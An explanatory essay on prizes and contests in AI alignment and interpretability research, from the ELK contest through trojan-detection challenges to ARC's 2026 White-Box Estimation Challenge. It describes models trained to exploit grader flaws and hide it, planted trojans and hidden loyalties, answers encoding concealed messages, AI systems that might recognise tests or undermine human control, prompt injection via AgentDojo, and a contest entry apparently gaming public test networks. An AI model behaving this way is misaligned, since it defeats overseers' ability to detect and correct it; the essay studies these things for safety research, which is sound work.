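The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited training methods that would produce a direct translator. The organisers answered each proposal with a counterexample, a possible situation in which the method would produce a reporter that gave wrong answers even though the predictor had the right ones. The situation did not have to be likely, because the centre wanted a method that worked in the worst case.

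A proposal earned $5,000 if it overcame every counterexample already on the centre's list, so that the centre had to add a new assumption to defeat it. It could earn up to $50,000 if the centre had not considered the idea before and found it promising enough, or if the centre needed a new idea to defeat it. A proposal could therefore win a prize even if the centre defeated it. The list of counterexamples made this resemble a target rule, but the centre decided what counted as new and warned that the rules "aren't fully precise".

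The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains how the main proposals failed. One idea was to reward a reporter whose answers varied with the predictor's activations, since a human simulator gives the same answer whether or not the picture is fake. But a reporter could use the activations as random numbers to pick a different plausible story each time. The centre had already listed this counterexample, so the best such proposals received only honourable mentions.

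The most popular approach was to reward answers that helped a second AI system with a task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. True answers would help, but the reporter could also encode useful information in its wording. If it could phrase each answer in four ways, ten answers could carry any of about a million messages, whether or not the answers were true. Entrants tried to prevent this by limiting the possible answers and checking them for consistency. The reporter could still encode a message in its answers to questions that no observation settled, such as what was happening on the dark side of the Moon. This objection required an extra assumption, so the centre paid for proposals that forced it to make that assumption.

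Sam Marks, a mathematician, received $20,000 in the first stage for an approach based on continuity. In a hypothetical series of thefts, the screen goes up in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth theft it takes about two milliseconds and happens between two camera frames. Almost nothing has changed since the ninth theft, so a direct translator gives nearly the same answers, but a human simulator suddenly switches from "the diamond has gone" to "the diamond is there". Training could penalise such jumps.

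Measuring how much the world has changed is difficult. Comparing the predictor's activations relies on similar activations meaning similar situations. But a predictor might store its picture of the world as something like sentences, where adding the word "not" is a small change that greatly alters the meaning. Direct translation would then produce large jumps too. The centre had not found a definition of continuity that avoided this problem.

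The centre received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody received the maximum prize of $50,000, and ELK remained unsolved.

### What the centre got for its money

The number and quality of the proposals surprised the organisers, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to them. But most explored approaches the centre had already considered, and the proposals resembled one another more than the organisers had expected. They also admitted that their standards had differed somewhat between the two halves of the contest, and that they had no time to correct their mistakes.

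The centre had said that a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, so repetition was less of a failure than it would have been in a contest purely for new ideas. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the funder Open Philanthropy, encouraged newcomers to enter. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that his proposals would have earned $15,000 if he had not been on the centre's board. In a comment on that announcement, another entrant said the work had mostly led to dead ends but had taught them some basics of machine learning.

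Some winners later did related research. Marks went into interpretability and joined Anthropic. Jacob Hilton, who won at least $10,000, joined the Alignment Research Center and wrote *AlgZoo*, which presents a set of tiny networks. Hilton was already working at OpenAI when he entered, so the contest did not introduce him to AI research. It may have helped him and the Center see that they would work well together, which is useful to an employer but hard to distinguish from ordinary recruitment.

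The contest also raised the problem of dividing credit for an idea. David Dalrymple, who received $5,000 for an earlier proposal, estimated that he would have been half as likely to think of it without a comment by Scott Viteri. He suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the money, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which they could join. Viteri adds nothing if he comes first, because his comment alone would produce no proposal, and a half if he comes second, because he raises the chance of a proposal from a half to one. The average is a quarter, or $1,250. Dalrymple believed that the centre had followed his suggestion.

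Later in 2022 the Alignment Research Center described a different problem as central to its approach to ELK. The problem was how to formalise the practice of treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. The work came from Christiano and his collaborators, not from a winning proposal, and eventually led to the White-Box Estimation Challenge.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

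The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from June to October 2022, combined measurement with judgment. Language models usually improve as developers make them larger and train them longer. The contest asked for important tasks on which they get worse instead, an effect called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes prizes worth up to $250,000 in total: a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 each and ten third prizes of $5,000 each.

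Each entrant supplied at least 300 questions and tested them on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so nobody could win by finding a quirk of one company's models. Reviewers also judged how important the task was. The organisers received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded only 11 third prizes, worth $55,000 in all. McKenzie and colleagues explain that many tasks showed the effect, but none demonstrated serious real-world consequences convincingly enough for a larger prize.

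In one winning task, models had to judge whether a person was right to accept a bet. In one question, David has a 94 percent chance of losing $50 and a 6 percent chance of winning $5, so he would lose $46.70 on average. He plays and wins, but accepting was still a mistake. Ten solved examples come before the question, and in all of them good bets win and bad bets lose. Small models answered more or less at random. Many larger ones followed the misleading pattern and answered that David had chosen well.

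McKenzie and colleagues sorted the 11 tasks by four likely causes: misleading examples like these, memorised text that overrides an instruction, imitation of human errors, and an easy task that a model can confuse with the intended one. The organisers developed this classification, probably the contest's main conceptual result, by comparing the entries.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reported tests of Google's PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Only four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then rose as models grew, and on one it improved throughout. Wei and colleagues suggested that medium-sized models learn the wrong task and larger ones learn to ignore it. Adding one solved example to the prompt ended the steady decline on the remaining four. The tasks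 were still difficult, though, and on several the largest model did no better than the smallest.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of the tasks. Most scores stayed level or improved when the models reasoned for longer, and the models nearly solved the betting task. All three also scored above 98 percent on a task about a rule of logic. That result is less impressive because the correct answer always seemed to be "yes", as a reader of *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* had noticed.

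The idea of inverse scaling outlasted the winning examples. Gema and colleagues built new tasks on which more reasoning made models less accurate. In one task, they told models that someone had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probabilities, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from almost 100 percent to 85–90 percent as it reasoned longer.

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for inverse scaling in models that process both images and text. On a jigsaw task, a model with 4 billion weights scored 84 percent, while one from the same family with 32 billion scored 62 percent. Across all tasks, a smaller model beat a larger one in 375 of 10,434 comparisons. Some of these results are probably due to chance, but 13 types of task showed the effect in at least three of the four model families. The term "inverse scaling" predates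 the prize, so the contest did more to establish the subject than to discover it.

### Open problems and safety tests

The AI Alignment Awards of 2022 and 2023 offered prizes of up to $100,000 for work on two problems. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it later. The other was designing a capable system that neither resists shutdown nor tries to cause it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, one of the winners, proposed training systems to have no preference between being shut down early or late. He and colleagues later tested the idea on small simulated agents, so it has had some use beyond the contest, though mainly in his own research.

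SafeBench, which the Center for AI Safety ran in 2024 and 2025, offered $250,000 for benchmarks, or standard tests, of AI risks and safeguards. Its winners included Cybench, a collection of tasks from hacking competitions, and AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions hidden in emails or other data can hijack an AI agent. AI companies and government institutes have used both. Their creators had published them in 2024, before the judges announced the winners, so for these two SafeBench was partly a recognition prize. The judges could see whether other people found a test useful, which is much harder with a new theory.

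### Prizes for explaining networks

Interpretability prizes have a shorter record. In 2017 the online journal *Distill*, which Olah helped found, announced a prize for clear explanations of machine learning. Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* lists an initial endowment of $125,000 from Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy hoped that rewarding good explanations would encourage a culture in which people try to fully understand how machine-learning systems work.

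Open Philanthropy also estimated what its own $25,000 would change. It saw a 60 percent chance that the prize would run equally well without its help, a 30 percent chance that it would run less well, and a 10 percent chance that it would not happen. Few sponsors publish such an estimate. The prize left little public trace. Prizes also need people with time to judge the work, and *Distill* stopped publishing in 2021, when its editors cited burnout.

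Martian announced its $1 million prize in December 2025. It named four problems with current interpretability research:

- **Generality.** An explanation may fit the cases a researcher tested and fail on others.
- **Usefulness.** Engineers rely on few interpretability tools, and simpler methods often work better. Google DeepMind, for example, found that sparse autoencoders did worse on a safety task than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations.
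- **Completeness.** Researchers have explained small parts of what a model does, with no clear way to combine them into an account of the whole.
- **Scale.** Detailed explanations take enormous effort even for small models. Current systems also use tools and reason over many steps, so explaining one pass through the network does not explain how they reach an answer.

Martian says it will award both grants and prizes, according to how much progress a paper could make on these problems. The grants can fund work before there are results, but judging what a paper could achieve requires a forecast, as in the carbon-removal XPRIZE. The four problems can also conflict, because Martian wants both mathematical foundations and tools that outperform every simple alternative, and a new theory may take years to produce such a tool.

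Martian chose to focus on models that write computer code. People can run a program, inspect its intermediate values and often say exactly what it should do, which makes it easier to investigate which algorithm a model has used. Code is also a major commercial use of language models, so customers would pay for a useful explanation. But a program can pass its tests even if the explanation of the model that wrote it is wrong. Martian therefore also wants benchmarks built around a known mechanism, as in contests with planted answers. It is unclear whether Martian has paid anyone yet.

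### New people, old work and larger sums

The second round of the AI Alignment Prize gave $5,000 to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a 67-page paper. A commenter on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement AI alignment prize round 2 winners and next* (2018) objected that Everitt and Hutter had clearly been writing the paper anyway, so the award had not stimulated new work. The reply evidently came from Christiano, since it referred to money he would otherwise keep. He wanted people who did good alignment work to have plenty of money, whether or not a prize had motivated them. He also thought that a rule against rewarding existing work would push every winner to claim that the prize had made a difference, which would be hard to check.

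The organisers closed the prize after the fourth round because participation kept falling. In the discussion of Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* (2019), one person observed that none of the winners seemed to have had a full-time project outside alignment. Turner replied that he had been doing other research and coursework. Several people said established researchers' polished work had discouraged them from entering. Others thought the organisers had given up too soon. If a few people produce most of the valuable research, a sponsor may have to pay established researchers for a year or more before talented outsiders trust the prize enough to spend six months on an idea.

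Over the four rounds, the number of entries fell by three quarters even though the amount paid per entry rose more than fivefold, so the prize money was apparently not what drew most people in. This decline went against one person's argument that participation should stabilize on its own because fewer rivals mean a better chance of winning, which the entry arithmetic in the first section also implies. Slepnev thought the novelty had worn off and that the prize offered too little prestige and too little money.

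One commenter proposed a much larger scheme, in which a productive safety researcher could expect to live on prizes alone. It would have no rounds and would pay whenever an advance passed a threshold. Slepnev doubted that anyone would do good work for a chance of money unless the sum was absurdly large, and expected ten times the money to attract mostly bad entries.

The Wolfskehl Prize drew hundreds of false proofs, which supports Slepnev's fear. The ELK contest is evidence against it, because it paid more than four times as much as all rounds of the AI Alignment Prize together and the entries were better than its organisers expected. But the organisers also gave feedback on rough outlines and published the counterexamples, so money was not the only difference between the two contests.

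A large prize would not necessarily be cheaper than salaries. If 20 researchers each need $100,000 a year and each wins once every four years, each win must pay $400,000. Five wins a year then cost the sponsor $2 million, the same as 20 salaries. The sponsor gains by paying only for results, but the researchers have to survive the years without a win, and many would want extra money for taking that risk.

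The time a prize takes up is harder to avoid. An organiser of the AI Alignment Prize said the main resource it used was time, and people who can judge alignment research are usually people who could be doing it. If each of the 197 ELK proposals took two hours to assess, the total would be about ten weeks of full-time work. A commenter on the fourth round thought AI safety camps, where beginners work on projects together, were a significantly better use of resources. Someone concluded in another reply that beginners need gradual rewards, and that a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might work better than a competition. But mentoring needs the same scarce experts as judging.

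Another suggestion was to run two separate prizes. One would honour the best work, whoever had funded it, and give the field prestige. The other would support people without funding, and any salary, grant or other prize the winner had already received for the same work would be deducted from the award.

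## Interpretability contests with planted answers

Judging an explanation of a neural network takes so much expert time partly because nobody knows the right explanation beforehand. Some organisers get round this by building a hidden property into a network and scoring entrants on how well they recover it.

The planted property may be a rule for sorting inputs, an objective the network conceals, or a trojan, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In one contest, an image network labelled wallets as orangutans whenever the picture contained a small green star.

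### Two puzzles with secret rules

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published two small networks without revealing the rules he had used to label their training examples. Entrants had to recover each rule and explain, with evidence, how the network worked. Casper and Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, offered $750 per puzzle, payable to charity. Casper thought researchers too often chose networks and tasks that were easy to explain, and he wanted a test they had not chosen themselves.

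The first network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two classes. Casper's rule compared each picture pixel by pixel with one particular "1" and added up the differences in brightness. Pictures with a small or a large total went into class 1, and the rest went into class 0. A picture with a large total looks like a photographic negative of the "1".

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both puzzles and described their solution to the first in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*. They plotted the activations of a 200-neuron layer along the two directions of greatest variation. The plot was V-shaped, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along the arms. They then generated the image that activated each neuron most. Of the 200 neurons, 48 detected the "1", 31 detected its negative and 121 did nothing useful. If either group of detectors fired strongly enough,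 the network output class 1.

Their version of the rule looks different from Casper's. With *x* for a pixel's brightness in the picture and *c* for the same pixel in the "1", both from 0 to 1, they added up *x*(*c* − ½), while Casper had added up |*x* − *c*|. But if every *c* is exactly 0 or 1,

Σ|*x* − *c*| = Σ*c* − 2Σ*x*(*c* − ½),

and Σ*c* is the same for every picture, so the two sums sort pictures in the same way. The edges of a handwritten stroke are grey, which makes the match approximate. The solvers' rule agreed with the network on 96.2 percent of pictures.

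They tested the explanation with causal scrubbing, which replaces each neuron's activation with its activation on a different picture, chosen so that the explanation predicts no change in the network's answer. Between 93 and 94 percent of the answers stayed the same.

The second network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind language models. It took two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and answered 0 or 1. Casper's rule was a short program with squares, square roots and remainders, but Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network had not learned it. The network mostly ran two checks, and answered 1 if both passed. Each check added a stored value for the first number to a stored value for the second and compared the total with a threshold. In effect, the network had memorised the pattern in its training examples and filled the gaps from nearby points. Causal scrubbing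 based on this explanation also preserved 94 percent of the network's answers. However, the solvers argued that nobody could feasibly recover Casper's program from the weights.

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper declared the second puzzle solved "with an asterisk", and he and Nanda donated the full $1,500. Like the judges of Poincaré's memoir, he accepted a solution that a strict reading of the question would have excluded. Nobody had explained why the network's mistakes clustered along the curved boundaries between its two answers, and he still wanted to know.

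In the second puzzle, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had recovered the mechanism without the rule. Another person had solved the first puzzle's rule without the mechanism, just by trying inputs with help from a hint that showed the "1". Scoring only the rule would have rewarded that person and rejected Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's second solution. Some later puzzles are scored this way, including three on transformers by Acelas, for which a program checks how well a submission matches held-out examples.

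### Finding trojans from the weights

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge offered $50,000, funded by Open Philanthropy. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues trained thousands of small image networks for it, as they describe in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023). To make the trojans hard to detect, they started from clean networks and kept the altered versions statistically similar to the originals. In the final round, entrants had to detect trojans made with a method that another contestant had designed to evade detection.

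| Task | Measure | Best existing method | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell altered networks from clean ones | AUROC | 73.7 | 99.98 |
| Name the answer the trigger produces | Accuracy | 55.7 | 98.6 |
| Locate the trigger in the picture | Overlap | 6.6 | 28.4 |
| Final round: detect the evasive trojans | AUROC | 60.3 | 100 |

AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen altered network than to a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing scores 50. Overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true locations, divided by the total area they cover together. If 44 percent of each of two equal squares lies inside the other, their overlap is about 28 percent.

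The winner of the first task trained a simple model to recognise the altered networks from summary statistics of each layer's weights. A team in the final round scored 100 with a neural network that read the weights directly. Both methods used the networks' internals, but neither explained what an altered network computed. Entrants also had 1,000 labelled networks to learn from, made in the same way as the test networks, which someone inspecting a model from an unknown source would rarely have.

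From 2020, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a larger programme called TrojAI, with funded teams and a public leaderboard. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, conclude that weight analysis works best on small models and much less well on large ones. Working backwards from a model to its trigger was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Methods that worked on images often failed on text.

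### A thousand triggers in a language model

The 2023 challenge moved to language models. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists a reward of $30,000. It also lists 188 participants for the smaller of two models and 121 for the larger. Each model contained 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target texts. Entrants knew all the target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

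Half of the score measured how closely the wording of an entrant's guesses matched the planted triggers, and the other half measured whether the guesses made the model produce the target text. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on the smaller model, the winning team scored 0.167 out of 1 for matching the triggers and 0.987 for producing the target text. Random sentences in the style of the example triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 for matching, through chance overlaps in wording. The winners had therefore shown almost no ability to recover what the organisers planted.

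The winning team used the model's internals to guide its search, but most teams scored nearly perfectly on the second half, and even simple searches using only the model's outputs could do so. Organisers who plant a property do not know what else the network does. Here, many unplanned phrases also produced the target texts. An entrant who found one had discovered something true about the model, but the first half of the score counted it as a mistake.

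*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) cites the gap between the two scores as a reason to doubt that existing methods can reliably audit models. This conclusion is reasonable if the audit requires reconstructing a trigger exactly. But an auditor who only needs to know that a model can produce a harmful text may not need the original trigger.

### Explaining an image network to other people

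Casper and colleagues ran another contest, which ended in 2024, on a network that recognised everyday objects and contained 12 trojans that entrants knew about and four secret ones. For the known trojans, entrants had to produce pictures or captions that would help paid online workers pick the right trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5 percent of the time, and the best earlier method had reached 49 percent. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Yun and colleagues set a new record.

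Entrants could use any method to identify the secret trojans. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists a bounty of $1,000 per trojan, split among those who identified it. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

| Entry | Secret triggers found | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | 4 | Train an image generator to make patches that fool the network |
| Nicolson | 4 | Measure how strongly named concepts affect the network's activations |
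| Moore and colleagues | 3 | Reconstruct the trigger, then describe and redraw it with other AI models |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | 3 | Generate varied pictures that the network assigns to the target class |
| Nguyen | 1 | Use an existing search tool |

Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, works most directly with internal representations. It turns a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's activations, then measures how much a small move in that direction changes the network's output. Yun and colleagues did equally well by generating pictures and checking how the network classified them. Both entries compared the altered network with a clean one, which removed many false leads, but a developer looking for a flaw in a new model may have no clean version to compare it with.

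Multiple methods have now helped people identify triggers that were objects or patches. Triggers that changed the style of a whole picture, such as by giving it a wood texture, remained hard to recognise. Nicolson and colleagues also applied TextCAVs outside the contest, to a network that analyses chest X-rays.

### Looking for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks, one of the ELK prizewinners, and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment called an auditing game. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). Access clearly helped,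 but the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because searching the training data also produced strong clues.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human players with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden loyalty to Russia's interests, in each copy of a model with 70 billion weights. They used two ways of training each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

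With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 percent by having a second AI model write many varied inputs for the target, without looking inside it. Tools that read or changed activations did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models but lowered it by 3.8 percentage points on the hardest group, where no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

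Interpretability tools helped with some behaviours. The agent found one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, while two of the tools that only varied the inputs each found it in 15. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions.

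### Whether planted properties are too easy to find

Organisers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning, or further training, an existing model on a small set of examples. This can leave marks that a behaviour learned in ordinary training would not. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals. They gave both versions random web text, subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged the result over the first few words. A model that had learned false facts about baking produced differences that translated into words about cooking, although the text was unrelated to food. An AI agent with this information identified specific details of the training over 30 times better than agents that could only chat with the models.

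*Diff Mining* (2026) obtained similar results by comparing the two versions' next-word predictions. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, yet the comparison still identified the words "kitten" and "furry".

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, a model said in 26 of 30 attempts that a piece of code returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. When the investigators renamed "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. An AI agent then had to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Three interpretability tools that had helped in auditing games did not make its predictions any better than reading the conversation alone.

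This is the best evidence for the objection, though the comparison is inexact because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering a hidden behaviour. The tools' output usually included descriptions of both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never linked them as cause and effect. Some of the failure may therefore be due to the task rather than the absence of planted traces.

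Defenders of planted answers can reply that finding them is a minimum standard. Casper and colleagues call their trojan contest a "basic sanity check", and there is little reason to trust a tool with subtler properties if it cannot find one that someone deliberately inserted. Some planted properties are also hard to find, as the 2023 triggers and the hardest *AuditBench* models show. Work on trojans can also help with accidental flaws. Reese and colleagues found that networks develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that some of the programme's methods could help find and fix them.

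Organisers can also make planted behaviours less conspicuous. Minder and colleagues mostly removed the traces by mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, though this sometimes weakened the behaviour too. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes measuring how natural the altered model is. A classifier should do no better than chance at telling its written reasoning from the original's, and the differences in activations between the two models should not reveal words related to the training.

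Passing such tests does not prove that the traces are gone. In the final round of the 2022 challenge, two of the three existing detectors did no better than chance on the evasive trojans, but new detectors then found every trojan. An organiser can remove only the traces that known methods reveal, and a prize gives entrants a reason to look for others.

Behaviours that arise on their own avoid this problem, and Karvonen and colleagues' system can investigate one for about $1 to $2. It uses the measured effect of each edit as ground truth. These measurements can show that a variable's name caused the model's mistake, but not how the network's weights produced the mistake from that name.

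## The White-Box Estimation Challenge of 2026

In the White-Box Estimation Challenge, entrants had to predict a neural network's behaviour from its weights. The Alignment Research Center and the contest website AIcrowd opened the contest in May 2026 and later raised its prizes to more than $150,000. Entrants were given networks with random weights and had to estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer over random inputs, using a limited amount of computation. The organisers checked these estimates against averages they got by running each network roughly a billion times, so they didn't have to plant a property in the network to have a known answer.

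According to the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the long-term aim is to answer questions such as whether an advanced AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Running the system on many inputs may not answer this. If it misbehaved on one input in a billion, 65,000 random tests would have about one chance in 15,000 of including such an input, and a capable system might recognise a deliberate test. The centre therefore wants mechanistic estimates, which are estimates of a network's behaviour made from its weights without running it on samples.

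Even tiny trained networks are hard to analyse this way, so the centre began with random ones and hopes to adapt the methods to each step of training. A random network has learned nothing, so even a perfect entry would not explain anything a trained network does. The contest tests whether a prize can buy a mathematical tool that such explanations may need. The centre describes its earlier prizes as more pedagogical or less central to its research than this one.

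### The task and the score

The networks have *n* neurons in each of *L* layers. With *x* for the list of *n* inputs and *W*ₗ for the table of weights in layer *l*,

*h*₀ = *x* and *h*ₗ = ReLU(*W*ₗ*h*ₗ₋₁),

where ReLU replaces each negative number with zero. The inputs are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The weights are random too, with mean 0 and variance 2/*n*, which keeps the numbers at about the same size from layer to layer. An entry is a program that receives the weights and returns an estimate of the average of each number in the last layer.

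AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* gives the score for one network as

MSE × max(0.5, *C*/*B*),

where *C* is the computation the program used and *B* is the budget, both in FLOPs. Lower is better. If a program uses 80 percent of the budget, for example, its error counts for 80 percent. If it goes over the budget, it gets the score for answering zero everywhere. The organisers must soon have lowered the floor of 0.5, because some Phase 1 entries have multipliers as low as 0.11. In Phase 2 the floor was 0.1.

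After a warm-up round, Phase 1 opened on 18 June. Phase 2 followed in August or soon after and closed on 17 October. The table combines the terms in AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The number of runs is based on about 2*n*²*L* FLOPs for each run of a network.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
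| Network | 256 wide, 32 deep | 1,024 wide, 16 deep |
| Budget per network | 272 billion FLOPs | 2,199 billion FLOPs |
| Runs the budget pays for | About 65,000 | About 65,000 |
| Prizes for best score | $25,000, $10,000, $5,000 | $50,000, $20,000, $10,000 |
| Prize for best algorithmic contribution | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The organisers would award prizes based on how entries performed on new networks that nobody had seen, not on the public leaderboard. Each team could choose up to two entries per phase for this test. The organisers explained this in *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, in reply to marius_binner, who had noticed a suspicious entry. It used exactly the same amount of computation on every hidden network but varying amounts on the public ones, as if it could detect which were public.

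The score prizes followed a target rule, while the contribution prize was judged. The Alignment Research Center said in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) that it would probably choose the entry whose new mechanistic ideas improved most on known methods. It was less interested in heavy sampling, tuned constants and AI-written code that nobody could decipher. Entrants had to submit a technical write-up and disclose how much of the work a language model had done.

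### Two ways to estimate an average

Sampling runs the network on random inputs and averages the results. If a neuron's output has variance *V*, the mean squared error after *N* independent runs is

*V*/*N*.

In Phase 1, qi_zhang5 estimated *V* at about 0.0405. That gives an error of about 620 billionths with 65,000 runs, close to the 647 billionths that the organisers' sampler scored. Halving the number of runs doubles the error but also halves the share of the budget used, so the score stays the same until that share reaches the floor. A sampler can therefore improve its score only by choosing inputs that better represent the whole distribution or by using less compute per run.

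Mathematics can sometimes supply the average directly. If a neuron receives one standard normal input *z* with a weight of 1, its average output is

∫₀^∞ *z* e^(−*z*²/2)/√(2π) d*z* = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

The variance of this output is 0.341, so sampling would need about 1.4 million runs to get within 0.0005 of the answer on average, while the formula takes a few operations.

Cumulant propagation extends this calculation to a whole network. Wilson Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center published the version from which the contest started in May 2026, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Instead of passing inputs through the layers, it passes statistics:

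1. In the first layer, each neuron adds up normal inputs, so its total is also normal. If the weights are 3 and 4, the variance is 3² + 4² = 25 and the standard deviation is 5.
2. A formula gives the average after the ReLU. For a normal total with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, it is *μ*Φ(*μ*/*σ*) + *σφ*(*μ*/*σ*), where *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of that point. In the example, the average is 5 × 0.399 = 1.99.
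3. Similar formulas give the covariances, which measure how the outputs of two neurons vary together.
4. The next layer's weights combine these averages and covariances into a mean and variance for each new total, and the calculation returns to step 2.

After the first layer, the totals are no longer exactly normal. Suppose a second-layer neuron adds two independent outputs, each with the average of 0.399 found above. The total is never negative, so the ReLU changes nothing and the true average is 0.798. But a normal distribution with the same mean and variance falls below zero 17 percent of the time, so the formula in step 2 gives 0.871.

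Cumulants describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first is the mean and the second is the variance, or the covariance for two neurons. The third measures lopsidedness and is zero for a normal distribution. Wu and colleagues' method can carry the third cumulant through the layers and use it to correct the average. In the example, the correction of −0.039 lowers the estimate to 0.833 and removes about half the error. Several participants apparently added this term instead of subtracting it, which would give 0.910 here. They concluded that third cumulants made their estimates worse.

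Tracking more detail takes more computation. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 covariances, nearly 17 million third cumulants and more than 4 billion fourth cumulants, so a program has to store the higher ones in compressed form. Wide networks need less correction, because a sum of many weakly related outputs is closer to a normal distribution. If a neuron added 1,024 independent outputs instead of two, its skewness, a standard measure of lopsidedness, would fall from 1.16 to 0.05. Deep networks are harder, because errors in one layer carry into the next.

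### Phase 1: better directions for sampling

Variants of sampling tended to do best in Phase 1, according to AIcrowd. In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, the participant jamesrahenry (2026) used a language model to help survey the methods entrants had described publicly. Most of the scores and findings in the census come from the entrants themselves.

Many of the best published entries used the fact that doubling an input to these networks doubles the output. This holds because no neuron adds a constant, and ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, whatever their size. An entrant can therefore account for the input's Euclidean length exactly and sample only its direction. An input of 256 standard normal numbers has an average length of 15.98, so the answer is 15.98 times the average output for inputs of length 1.

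Several teams then replaced random directions with a fixed set of 66,048. The set has 129 groups, each with 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites. Lines along directions from different groups meet at about 86 degrees. In two dimensions, the same idea gives the horizontal and vertical axes and the two diagonals, which meet the axes at 45 degrees. Spreading the directions this evenly leaves fewer gaps than choosing them at random.

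skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, reported a score of 155 billionths with this set, 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. The error itself was only 2.7 times lower. The rest of the gain came from using about 64 percent of the budget, partly through a fast way of calculating the first layer.

Two participants proved theorems about these directions. ely2sh considered sets made from groups of perpendicular directions and their opposites, and proved that for random networks of unlimited width and any depth, the average error is lowest exactly when every pair of groups meets at equal angles, as in the fixed set. kaileh57 proved that at a depth of 32, no choice of up to 66,048 directions with non-negative weights can reduce the fixed set's expected error by more than 0.0233 percent. A computer verified the numerical part of this proof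 with exact bounds on rounding.

The second theorem means that other researchers can stop looking for better fixed directions. It also shows that there was little to gain from them, since by kaileh57's calculation the set's expected error is only a third lower than that of the same number of random directions in opposite pairs. The theorem is useful for estimating averages in many dimensions, but the same directions are used for every network, so it doesn't help explain how a particular network's weights produce its outputs.

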